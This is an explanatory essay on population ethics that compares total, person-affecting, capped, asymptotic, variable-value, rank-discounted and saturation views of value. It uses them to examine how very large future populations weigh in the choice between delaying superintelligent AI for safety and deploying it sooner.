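# Bounded and Capped Value Functions for Very Large Future Populations

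## Why very large future populations dominate the choice between speed and safety

A bounded value function scores outcomes so that none can exceed some fixed finite score, however many happy people it contains. Philosophers have proposed such functions, and several close relatives, largely to avoid a problem that arises if every life that might ever exist adds equally to the value of an outcome. The people who could live over the next billion years then count for so much that the interests of everyone alive today hardly matter. This is an old problem in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The prospect of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, has made it a practical one.

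Suppose the people in charge of a superintelligent AI system can launch it now or wait a year. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, which lowers the chance that it kills everyone. But many people whom the system might have saved, if it worked as intended, would die during that year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million over the year. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, sees reasons on both sides in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks "an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but he also recalls that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later.

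The year is a stylised figure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants development to slow down but rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Häggström, who wants development to stop, finds this hopelessly inadequate.

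We can calculate the choice using two ideas. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and the expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting a year lowers the chance of universal death from 10 percent to 9 percent. With some eight billion people alive, waiting then saves 80 million lives in expectation. That is fairly close to the 62 million deaths during the year of waiting, but a better comparison would account for how many of those 62 million people the system could have saved and how many years of life each group stood to lose.

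That count includes only people alive now. Whether it should include anyone else depends on one's axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. On the person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who already exist or will exist anyway matters, so creating extra happy people is not in itself a gain. On the total view, or totalism, an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it, no matter who has it or when they live. The value of N people at an average welfare of w is N × w. Andreas Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that, on the total view, an additional life worth living always improves the outcome by the same amount, however large the population already is. If everyone died tomorrow, the deaths of eight billion people would therefore, on this view, be only a small part of the loss, and most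 of it would be the lives that never began.

### What delay and extinction cost on the total view

The size of that remainder depends on how many people could still live. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, gives a cautious estimate. The estimate assumes only a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so 10¹⁷ people would live if humanity lasted that long. The expected number is a thousandth of that, 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion people. Any real chance of settling space or creating conscious digital minds raises the expected number.

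*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom took the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, using technology for whose feasibility he thought others had made a strong case. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. Each century of delay therefore loses the potential for about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person, Bostrom offered a more conservative estimate based on ten billion biological humans around each star. That makes 10²³ people at a time, and more than 10¹³ potential lives lost per second. His argument depends on these numbers being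 huge, not on their exact values.

Bostrom argued that safety matters more than speed when future populations could be very large. Bringing space settlement forward by a single second would create more lives than any charity could hope to save, but a civilisation that destroys itself never settles space at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays people can realistically cause last years or decades. He therefore concluded that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of some permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

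He did not give the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the settled future lasts T years and produces value at a steady rate. A delay of d years loses d/T of that value, and one more percentage point of survival probability adds a hundredth of it. If survival was already likely, the two balance when d is about T/100, which is 10 million years for a future of one billion years and more for a longer one. If survival was doubtful, the acceptable delay is longer, because the delayed future might never have come anyway. The number of people per star multiplies both the loss and the gain, so it cancels out. For future people, the argument for safety over speed therefore requires a long future but not a large population.

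Population size comes in when one sets future people against people alive now. Take 10¹⁴ as the number of lives to expect if humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI, and let waiting remove one percentage point of extinction risk:

0.01 × 10¹⁴ = 10¹² future lives, against 8 × 10⁹ people alive today.

The expected gain from reducing the risk is 10¹² lives, or 125 times the present population. If advanced medicine gave everyone alive now a life worth twenty ordinary ones, the benefit would be 1.6 × 10¹¹ lives, still less than a sixth of that gain. Even a risk reduction of one in ten thousand would save 10¹⁰ expected lives if the future holds 10¹⁴, which is more than the number of people alive now. With 10³⁸ lives per century, a reduction of one part in 10²⁸ would save as many in a single century. Such results raise the worry about fanaticism, the preference for a tiny chance of a sufficiently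 enormous good over the certainty of a very good outcome.

All of this assumes that future lives will be worth living. Bostrom calls that a weak assumption, because people commonly think current lives are worthwhile and a civilisation able to cross space could surely secure decent conditions. Mogensen is less sure. He notes that those who write hopefully about the long future tend to describe what humanity could achieve rather than predict what it will, and that the total view can count against human survival if humans displace a larger sum of animal welfare. These doubts affect the sign or size of the future's value, but they do not make the present matter more by comparison, because a very bad future would outweigh the present just as a very good one would.

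### What changes on a person-affecting view

Bostrom's answer in the person-affecting case also depended on how long people now alive could hope to live. If none of them will survive to enjoy the resources of space, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. With some six billion people alive when he wrote, he placed this loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing extinction risk is then one very important concern among others, and where to direct one's efforts depends on detailed calculation.

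Bostrom thought it unwise to put the chance of radical life extension within current lifetimes below, say, 1 percent. If a person can keep gaining from more years and greater mental powers without the gains tailing off, even a 1 percent chance of billions of subjective years is worth an astronomical amount to that person. Extinction would deprive people alive now of that chance, but so would dying of old age before the technology arrives, which is a reason for speed. On the total view, safety takes priority whenever it conflicts with speed. On the person-affecting view, the risk of dying in a catastrophe has to be weighed against the risk of dying while waiting. Bostrom modelled that trade-off in 2026 and found that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

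The two views therefore imply different choices about the same launch, almost entirely because only the total view includes the 10¹⁴ or 10³⁸ people.

### Where a limit can go

Bostrom explicitly assumes that the evaluation is aggregative, meaning that it does not count one person's welfare for less because many other happy people exist, and that it does not discount welfare for coming later. He then loosened both conditions. Some part of the good, such as diversity, might yield less and less as the population grows, and the conclusion would still stand provided that some significant component of the good keeps adding up. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants a limit on value, because if 99 percent of the weight goes to a bounded value and 1 percent to total welfare, the 1 percent outweighs the rest once the population is large enough.

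Philosophers have put limits in three places, all of which Mogensen discusses. One is the value of a population. On a variable value view, the value of an outcome is its average welfare multiplied by a function of population size that rises steeply at first and eventually becomes almost flat, so the billionth life adds more than the trillionth. A related idea is that value stops growing because the lives become alike.

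Another option is to limit the function that ranks gambles and leave the value of outcomes unchanged. In decision theory, "utility" measures strength of preference, and it need not be proportional to the welfare in an outcome. Someone might agree that a future with twice as much welfare is twice as good, but refuse to accept twice the risk for it. As long as their utility keeps rising with total welfare, they agree with the total view in every choice between certain outcomes and disagree only when outcomes are uncertain.

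Very large future populations can also dominate the choice when one is unsure which moral theory is true. A common proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the sum over theories of one's credence in each theory times the value it gives an option. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in the person-affecting view and 1 percent confident in the total view, and a life counts equally on both. The one-point cut in risk is worth 10¹² lives on the total view, and 1 percent of that is 10¹⁰, more than the number of people alive today. Under this rule, a person who thinks totalism almost certainly false would still have to act much as a totalist does. Capping how much any one theory can contribute would prevent this, as would rescaling the theories so that each has the same amount at stake in a given choice.

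### Caps, asymptotes and functions that only flatten

"Limit" can refer to several shapes of value function. A concave function's increments shrink as its input grows, and it may or may not have an upper limit. A cap is a limit that the function reaches, after which additions add no value. An asymptotic bound is a limit that the function approaches but never reaches. The table compares the total view with an example of each. N is the number of people who ever live, in billions, all equally well off. The entries give the value of the outcome in billions of lives at full weight.

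| People who ever live | Total view: N | Cap: N up to 100, then 100 | Asymptotic bound: 100N/(N + 100) | Concave, no bound: 100 ln(1 + N/100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 100 billion | 100 | 100 | 50 | 69 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 100 | 90.9 | 240 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100,000 | 100 | 99.9 | 691 |
| 10³⁸ | 10²⁹ | 100 | just under 100 | 6,217 |

For small populations, all four columns nearly agree. The capped function stops rising at 100 billion people, so it gives a trillion lives and 10¹⁴ lives the same value. Under the asymptotic function, a larger happy population is always better, but all the lives beyond the first trillion together add slightly less value than the first ten billion, roughly 9.1 units in each case. Both functions are bounded, and they limit the value of a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk to at most one billion lives, compared with 10¹²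 on the total view.

The logarithmic function in the last column looks similar over the first few rows but has quite different consequences. It gives 10³⁸ lives the weight of only 6,217 billion, but it has no upper bound, so the value of a large enough population exceeds any given level. Concavity without a bound therefore raises the number of future people needed to outweigh the present but does not rule that result out.

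The level of a bound matters as much as whether there is one. The examples above level off at 100 billion lives, about a dozen times the present population. If the bound were 10²⁰ lives instead, the calculation with 10¹⁴ future people would give almost exactly the same result as the total view.

### When a bound is principled

Anyone can write down a function with a ceiling, and choosing the ceiling so that people alive now come out ahead is no evidence that they should. A bound is principled to the extent that it meets three conditions:

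1. There is a reason for it other than escaping the unwelcome conclusion.
2. That reason says roughly where the limit lies.
3. The bound behaves acceptably in cases it was not designed for.

Bounded utility has a justification that doesn't depend on any concern for future generations. Mogensen explains that if one extends the standard axioms of rational preference to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, utility has to be bounded, since with unbounded utility a person may prefer a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes. But the axioms do not fix the height of the bound or how quickly the curve bends towards it. If it bends slowly enough, Mogensen points out, even the difference between extinction and survival may fall on a stretch so nearly straight that one can ignore the curve, and bounding utility would then give no extra weight to people alive now.

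Variable value views have trouble with the third condition. They are meant to avoid giving endless weight to ever larger happy populations, but at large sizes they behave much like the view that ranks outcomes by average welfare alone. Mogensen recalls a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which most people have lives much worse than nothing, and the tyrants who torment them promise, truthfully, that any children they have will suffer slightly less. Having the children raises the average, so the outcome is better on the average view, and also on a variable value view once the suffering population is large enough.

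## Value that rises with population size and levels off

The philosophers and economists who developed variable value views mostly wanted to avoid what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. His statement of it, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* and paraphrased here, is that for a population of any size with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. The total view implies this because enough extra lives can make up for any loss of quality. On a scale where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, ten billion people at a welfare of 100 have a total of one trillion units, while 1.1 trillion people at a welfare of 1 have a total of 1.1 trillion. Future people can outweigh everyone alive today for the same reason, so a limit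 on value designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion also affects that comparison.

Ranking outcomes by average welfare avoids the conclusion but gives no weight to population size. Theodore Sider's *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (1991) uses a case of Parfit's in which Adam and Eve are the only people, each at a welfare of 100. They could create a hundred people at 99 without lowering their own welfare. The average would fall to about 99, so on the average view they would act wrongly. Sider thinks they clearly would not, and that quantity has some value, particularly when there are few people. Variable value views try to avoid the conclusion and still allow Adam and Eve to create the extra people by staying close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones.

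### Hurka's curves and Ng's formula

The philosopher Thomas Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, started from a judgement he thought many people share, that an increase in population has more value when there are few people than when there are many, even apart from its effects on those already alive. Sider reports that Hurka supported this with an analogy to endangered species. People go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species simply because so few remain, and perhaps something similar holds for human beings. Hurka drew a separate curve for each level of average welfare, with value rising as population grows and then flattening. The value of an outcome is the height, at its population size, of the curve for its average welfare.

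The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1989), in *What should we do about future generations?*, described a theory that maximises "number-dampened total utility". He named it Theory X′, after Theory X, Parfit's label for the undiscovered theory that would satisfy all his requirements. The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber, in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (2014), write Ng's rule in its general form as average welfare multiplied by a function f(n) of the number of people. If f(n) = n, the rule is the total view, and if f is constant, it is the average view. In the geometric version, each further life counts slightly less than the one before, by a constant factor r just below 1:

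value = average welfare × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = average welfare × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the value approaches average welfare divided by (1 − r). This limits only how much population size can add to the value. Doubling everyone's welfare still doubles the value, so if there is no limit to how good a single life can be, the value of outcomes has no upper bound either.

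Suppose we choose r so that the value of ten billion average lives is half the limit. Then r^(10¹⁰) = 1/2, so 1 − r is about 0.693 divided by ten billion, and the limit 1/(1 − r) is about 14.4 billion average lives.

| People who ever live | Value, in billions of average lives | Share of the limit | Welfare one more life needs to improve the outcome, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.97 | 7% | 3% |
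| 10 billion | 7.2 | 50% | 31% |
| 20 billion | 10.8 | 75% | 54% |
| 50 billion | 14.0 | 97% | 89% |
| 100 billion | 14.4 | 99.9% | 99.3% |

With these numbers, the hundred trillion future people in the cautious estimate add almost no more value than the first hundred billion would alone. If n includes the roughly 120 billion people who have already lived, the curve is already almost flat today.

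The last column follows from a short calculation. Adding a person raises the population factor f(n) slightly, which adds value in proportion to average welfare. It also raises or lowers the average, depending on whether the new person is better or worse off than the rest. The total effect is positive only if the new person's welfare, as a share of the average, exceeds 1 − n f′(n)/f(n), where f′ is the slope of f. This threshold is 0 on the total view, so any life worth living improves the outcome, and 1 on the average view. Under Ng's rule with this r, a new life in a population of ten billion must already be nearly a third as good as the average to add value.

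### How adding good lives can make things worse

Parfit's Mere Addition principle holds that adding lives worth living, without making anyone else worse off, never makes an outcome worse. Ng's rule violates this principle. With r as above, a population of 100 billion at an average welfare of 100 has a value of 1,441.3 billion units. Adding a billion people at a welfare of 90 lowers the value to 1,440.0 billion. Adding ten million people at −10 instead, whose lives are worse than nothing, lowers it only to 1,441.1 billion. The rule therefore ranks adding the ten million miserable people above adding the billion happy ones.

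The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this result the Sadistic Conclusion, and choosing a different curve does not remove it. In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) study theories that value a perfectly equal population of n people at f(n) times the gap between each person's welfare and a fixed reference level. They prove that any such theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion, provided that inequalities within a small group matter less and less as the rest of the population grows.

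Ng had already shown that Mere Addition leads to the Repugnant Conclusion when combined with a principle he named Non-Antiegalitarianism, on which a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size if its average welfare, and so its total, is higher. If two trillion people at a welfare of 0.5 are added to ten billion at 100, the outcome is no worse by Mere Addition, and average welfare is now just under 1. A population of the same size, 2.01 trillion, with everyone at exactly 1 is equal and has a higher average, so it is better. It follows that 2.01 trillion people with lives barely worth living are better than ten billion with excellent ones, which is an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion.

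Anyone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion must therefore reject one of the two principles. Theory X′ rejects Mere Addition, though Ng thought it did so only in the less compelling cases. But he found the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and favoured the total view over Theory X′ for comparing outcomes impartially. He added that when our own interests are at stake, we may still choose to be partial and trade off the good of future people against our own. This lets people alive now give themselves extra weight without claiming that later lives add less value.

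According to Sider, Hurka acknowledged that on his theory adding a life worth living can make the world worse if that life is below average, and thought this acceptable. But James Hudson argued in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* (1987) that Hurka's compromise is no improvement on the total or the average view. His best-known objection is that, on Hurka's theory, whether it is right to create a hermit who affects nobody would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

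### Sider's version and the price in inequality

Sider constructed a compromise between the total and average views that avoids this objection, which Hudson thought no such compromise could do. His theory, geometrism, ranks everyone whose life is worth living from best off to worst off. The best-off person's welfare counts in full, the next person's counts r times as much, the next r² times, and so on, where r is slightly less than 1. (Sider divides by powers of a number just above 1, which is equivalent.) People with lives worse than nothing form a separate list, which starts with the worst off and is discounted in the same way. The value of an outcome is the sum of the two lists.

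When everyone is equally well off, geometrism gives the same values as Ng's geometric formula, so it also levels off and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It satisfies Mere Addition too. When a new person with a life worth living joins the first list, everyone below them moves down one place. Each place then holds a welfare at least as high as before, and the list gains a positive entry at the end, so the sum rises.

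Ng's argument shows that a theory that keeps Mere Addition and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion has to reject Non-Antiegalitarianism. The table compares small populations under four rules, with r set at 0.9 so that the effects are easy to see. The last column covers rank-discounted utilitarianism, discussed later, which also weights people by position but starts with the worst off.

| Outcome | Total view | Ng | Sider | Rank-discounted |
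|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 100 | 1,000 | 651 | 651 | 651 |
| The same ten, and twenty people at 1 | 1,020 | 326 | 654 | 88 |
| The same ten, and one person at −1 | 999 | 623 | 650 | 585 |
| Two people at 100 | 200 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| One person at 130 and one at 68 | 198 | 188 | 191 | 185 |

In the last two rows, only Sider's rule ranks the unequal pair above the equal one, although the unequal pair has less total welfare. The effect grows with the population. If ten billion lives reach half the limit, then in a population of 100 billion, one more unit of welfare for the best-off person would make up for a loss of about 1,000 units for the worst-off.

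Nobody in this literature defends that result. Sider did not advocate geometrism, and wrote that it has "rather extreme results with respect to distributive justice". He used it to show that diminishing value and Mere Addition are compatible. He left open whether a better compromise exists, but Ng's argument implies that no compromise could keep both Mere Addition and the modest preference for equality.

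### Rank discounting

Asheim and Zuber came to the problem from climate policy. Economic models of climate change usually give welfare less weight the later it comes, so people living centuries from now count for almost nothing. Adding up everyone's welfare without this discount would require the present generation to make any sacrifice, provided that enough later generations each gained something from it. Leximin, the rule that gives absolute priority to the worst off, would never require such a sacrifice if all generations started out equally well off.

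Asheim and Zuber's alternative discounts by position in the distribution of welfare. The rule orders everyone who ever lives from the worst off to the best off and gives the person in place m a weight of βᵐ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. The full version applies these weights to the gap between a person's welfare and a critical level c, after a transformation that may give less weight to gains at higher levels. Because the weights add up to a finite sum, adding people at any given level can contribute only a limited amount. Date of birth makes no difference. If later generations are better off than earlier ones, the result resembles ordinary time discounting, and people alive now would weigh heavily against a flourishing future. If climate change makes later generations worse off, they get more weight than we do.

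Rank discounting has a better claim than the other versions to a justification besides avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Asheim and Zuber present it as an expression of aversion to inequality, which people hold for its own sake. *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* adds that a theory that treats people impartially risks letting either a single worst-off person or enough better-off people decide every comparison, and that rank discounting avoids both.

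Asheim and Zuber also derive their rule from seven axioms, one of which limits the value of population size. It requires that, if one outcome is better than another, there is some welfare level at which arbitrarily large populations, with everyone at that level, can rank between the two. The total view violates this axiom because a large enough population at any positive level is better than any fixed outcome. Asheim and Zuber stress that the axiom is weaker than a direct ban on the Repugnant Conclusion. But it comes close to one, because it denies that population size can have unbounded importance, and someone who accepts the total view would have no reason to grant it.

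Like Ng's, the rule violates Mere Addition, and in the small example the violation is larger. Adding twenty people at a welfare of 1 to ten people at 100 reduces the value from 651 to 88, because the newcomers take the first twenty places and everyone else gets a low weight. Adding one person at −1 reduces it much less, so the rule implies the Sadistic Conclusion in this case. Asheim and Zuber claim only to avoid what Arrhenius named the Very Sadistic Conclusion, on which any population of terrible lives is better than some population of good ones. Under their rule, unlike Ng's, adding a life worse than nothing always makes things worse.

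On Mere Addition, Asheim and Zuber reply that adding people with barely positive lives can increase inequality, and that critics often raise this point against the principle. The reply has some force for anyone who cares about inequality between people who never meet, but it is less convincing when the added people take nothing from anyone and are glad to be alive. Asheim and Zuber also prove that if one makes enough copies of any two populations, their rule ranks the copies as their version of leximin does. At the scale of a galactic future, the rule therefore gives almost all the weight to the very worst lives.

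### A logarithm, which never levels off

Some of these problems come from having a limit, so one might try a function that rises ever more slowly but without limit. The simplest candidate multiplies average welfare by the logarithm of the number of people. If average welfare stays the same, going from 10¹⁰ to 10⁴⁰ lives raises the base-10 logarithm from 10 to 40, so value only quadruples. On the total view, it increases by a factor of 10³⁰.

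In principle, a logarithmic rule still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Bossert and colleagues note that a number-dampened rule such as Ng's avoids that conclusion if and only if its function of population size is bounded, and a logarithm is unbounded. In practice, the populations required are implausibly large. Outweighing ten billion people with people a hundredth as well off would take 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ simulated lives per century for the local supercluster, sustained for a billion years, gives only 10⁴⁵.

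The same holds for gambles. Suppose the choice is between ten billion lives for certain and some chance of 10⁴⁰ lives, with no one if the gamble fails. On the total view, the gamble is worth taking at any chance above one in 10³⁰. With the logarithm, the chance has to exceed one in four. A chance of one in a thousand would be enough if the prize were more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ lives, so enormous gambles can still be attractive to anyone who thinks such a prize possible. In a finite universe of roughly the size Bostrom assumed, this possibility has little effect.

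This comfort depends on how early the curve bends. With a plain logarithm, ten billion people count only ten times as much as ten people do, and a single person counts for nothing, which is hard to believe. We could stretch the curve so that it stays nearly straight for the first several billion lives, as the logarithmic function in the earlier table does. But then 10⁴⁰ lives have about 700 times the value of 10¹⁰, instead of the plain logarithm's four times. The plain logarithm also implies that adding a good life can make the outcome worse. In a population of two trillion, adding a person improves the outcome only if that person's welfare is at least 96.5 percent of the average.

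### Whether anything fixes the limit

Ten billion lives was a convenient choice for the population at which value reaches half its limit, and nothing in Hurka, Ng or Sider supports that number over another. Sider says only that the most plausible versions of his theory use a ratio close to one. Asheim and Zuber's axioms require β to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Their rule approaches a total view as β approaches 1 and leximin as β approaches 0.

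Two critics, Spears and Stefánsson, come closest to arguing for a particular value. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (2024), they ask the reader to suppose that the future is vast and that most people in it live much better than anyone does now. They then ask whether adding one more happy professor from a rich country of today, with no effect on anyone else, would make history as a whole worse. They expect the reader to say no. But the professor would lower the average, so the addition would count as a loss unless the curve were still rising fairly steeply after a very large number of lives.

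They put the past population at 120 billion, add an optimistic estimate of the future population, and solve for each rule's parameter. On the Ng-type rule, the limit has to be at least about 2.35 trillion average lives, more than 160 times the 14.4 billion of the worked example. For rank discounting, β has to be at least 0.999999999999777, which puts the limit near 4.5 trillion. They then return to the kind of comparison that worried Parfit and calculate how many people, each with 1 percent of the welfare of an excellent life, would outweigh ten billion excellent lives. The answer is 1 trillion on the total view, 1.30 trillion on the Ng-type rule, and 1.13 trillion on rank discounting.

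The result does not depend much on the exact curve. An earlier draft by Spears and Stefánsson, *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (2021), used an unbounded power function of population size. If the average life in history is three times as good as the professor's, the exponent has to be at least 0.67. Then 31.7 million people at a welfare of 0.1 are better than 1,000 people at 100. On the total view, just over a million people at 0.1 would be enough.

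A defender can answer that the Repugnant Conclusion is a claim about every population of excellent lives, and that the calibrated rules still deny it because several trillion excellent lives would be better than any number of poor ones. This is correct, but it helps only those who objected to the universal claim and do not mind ten billion excellent lives being outweighed by enough poor ones. The defender can also reject the judgement about the professor, as Hurka in effect did, or limit how much the welfare of any one life can count. Spears and Stefánsson mention this last option and note its drawback, that some very large gains to people already well off would then add nothing.

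The calibration removes most of the protection that the limit was supposed to offer people alive today. With a ceiling of 2.35 trillion average lives, the future can be worth nearly 300 times the present population of eight billion. A ceiling near 14 billion would reduce that ratio to less than two, but it would also imply that adding the professor to a long and flourishing history makes things worse. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead (2013) counts views of this kind among the strongest objections to his arguments for the importance of the far future, but concludes that they face extreme difficulties and cannot plausibly rebut those arguments. The conflict over the professor is one reason to think he may be right about the versions discussed here.

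Hurka's analogy with endangered species gives an independent reason to think that value levels off as population grows, but it doesn't support the kind of curve needed here. A species stops being endangered once it has thousands or perhaps millions of members, so the analogy would put the limit far below the number of people already alive. The special value of the last few animals may also lie in the survival of the species, or in a kind of life that would otherwise vanish. The Saturation View develops a related idea by tying the levelling-off to lives becoming alike.

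Aversion to inequality is a more promising basis for choosing β, because one can ask about it without mentioning future people. Suppose someone thinks that, among the eight billion people alive now, a gain to the worst-off person should count twice as much as the same gain to the best-off person. Under rank discounting, β raised to the power of eight billion is then one half, and the limit is about 11.5 billion lives. This limit would follow from a judgement about fairness, independently of the Repugnant Conclusion. But Asheim and Zuber's ranking includes everyone who ever lives. If the person instead applies the two-to-one judgement to the 120 billion people who have lived so far, the limit rises to about 173 billion, and the axioms give no basis for choosing between these limits.

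## Value that saturates as lives become alike

The rules of Hurka, Ng, Sider, and Asheim and Zuber depend only on how many people there are and how well off they are, so a trillion people who differ from one another have the same value as a trillion equally happy copies of one person. Hurka's analogy with endangered species suggests that kinds of life can be scarce even when lives are not. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) develops that idea into a formal theory. On this view, a good experience adds less value the more experiences like it there are, and the value of each kind of experience approaches a limit. William MacAskill wrote the draft for Forethought, a research organisation, and worked out the view with the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

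### From welfare to illumination

The units of value can be whole lives, single experiences, or other events that are good or bad for someone, such as the satisfaction of a preference. MacAskill leans towards experiences. Each experience has a type, which is its qualitative character, such as whether it is joy or awe, sight or touch, simple or complex, brief or long. Its type does not include how good it is for the person having it. The types form a landscape in which more similar types lie closer together.

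The value of a world then follows in four steps:

1. Each good experience adds intensity at its own point in the landscape, in proportion to its welfare, and less at points nearby. Outside a limited neighbourhood it adds none.
2. Adding up these contributions gives the total intensity at each point.
3. A saturation function, φ, converts the intensity at a point into illumination. It is concave, starts at 0, and approaches 1 without reaching it.
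4. The illumination of all the points, each weighted by the most value that point can hold, adds up to the positive value of the world. The same calculation for bad experiences gives the negative value, and the value of the world is the difference.

MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. Each experience sends current to the lamp above its own colour and to the lamps around it, and each extra unit of current adds a little less brightness.

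Suppose φ(x) = x/(1 + x), the function in MacAskill's example, and the types are far enough apart that welfare in one does not count toward another. Nine units of welfare in one type are worth 9/10, or 0.9. Three units in each of three types are worth 3 × 3/4, or 2.25. For comparison, the last column of the table replaces φ with a logarithm, which MacAskill does not propose.

| Where the welfare is | Total view | φ(x) = x/(1 + x) | ln(1 + x) |
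|---|---|---|---|
| 9 units in one type | 9 | 0.9 | 2.30 |
| 3 units in each of three types | 9 | 2.25 | 4.16 |
| 1 unit in each of nine types | 9 | 4.5 | 6.24 |
| 900 units in one type | 900 | 0.999 | 6.80 |

On both curves, nine units have more value when they are spread over more types. The curves differ on the last row, where all 900 units are in a single type. On the logarithm, this is better than nine units spread over nine types, but with a ceiling on each type it is much worse.

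In MacAskill's toy model, experiences also count towards neighbouring types. The model places nine types in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells hold experiences of substantial welfare, and the central cell holds those that are barely good or barely bad. A substantial experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. If 24 units go into the type in the middle of one side, six cells receive 4 units each. Each of those cells adds 4/5 to the value of the world, for a total of 4.8. Splitting the 24 units evenly among the eight outer types gives a value of about 6.4. No amount of welfare in a single type can bring the value above 6, whereas a varied world can approach 9. In the full theory, the landscape of types is vastly larger, and each experience reaches only a tiny part of it.

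### The case against a uniform future

MacAskill compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ in almost every respect, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better. An earlier post, *Population ethics and the value of variety*, makes a smaller comparison, between ten equally happy people who are exactly alike and ten who are all different.

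Most theories of population ethics imply that Homogeneity is better, because they accept two principles:

- **Pareto:** if the same people exist in two worlds, and in one of them somebody is better off and nobody is worse off, that world is better.
- **Anonymity:** if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose we raise everyone in Variety to the welfare of its best-off person and leave their lives otherwise as different as before. This improves the world by Pareto. The improved world has the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good by Anonymity. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. The total view, the average view and all the rules in the previous section satisfy both principles, so they all favour Homogeneity.

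Societies have not yet had to choose between such worlds, and attempts to impose uniformity have usually made people worse off. MacAskill expects digital minds, if they are possible, to change this. A civilisation could search for the mind that produces the most welfare from a given amount of resources and copy it without error, and the standard views imply that it should.

Besides the comparison, MacAskill appeals to choices within a single life. He thinks most people offered an extraordinarily long life would want many different wonderful experiences rather than the single best one repeated forever, even if they could never get bored. Some utilitarians judge an outcome by imagining that they will live every life in it, one after another. Anyone who does this and wants variety within a life has a reason to want it across lives. He also points to the special value of first instances. Michelangelo's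 *David* seems worth more than any of its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth.

Commenters on MacAskill's (2026) Effective Altruism Forum summary of *The Saturation View* raised several objections to these arguments. Paolo Lammens thinks the judgement in favour of Variety is an illusion. Lammens argues that if uniformity bored people, their welfare would be lower, and the case stipulates that it isn't, so marking Homogeneity down counts boredom twice. JKM applies the thought experiment to suffering. Given a choice between repeating one torture and alternating it with a slightly worse one, JKM would simply want less suffering. MacAskill has mixed feelings about this case and allows that bad experiences might all belong to one type.

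Lammens's point weakens the argument from a single life. Someone who chooses a varied life expects to live through the variety and enjoy it, and it is hard to be sure that this expectation plays no part in the preference. When the variety is spread across separate people, there may be nobody who notices it. The argument from first instances is open to a similar doubt. The replica of *David* is a lesser achievement because its maker had a model to copy. A sculptor who carved the same statue without having seen the original would arguably have achieved as much as Michelangelo.

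MacAskill's follow-up post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, addresses the philosopher Elliott Thornley's objection that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill accepts this, but replies that the claim that Variety is better concerns the pattern of value in the world. He argues that if Pareto rules out such claims, it also rules out the view that art, knowledge or wild nature has value apart from anyone's welfare. He adds that utilitarians usually deny that the boundaries between people matter morally, so one could think of all beings as parts of one collective person, who would want variety. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already accept values of that kind or find the idea of a collective person attractive. MacAskill acknowledges that the view probably won't move people who don't share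 the starting intuition.

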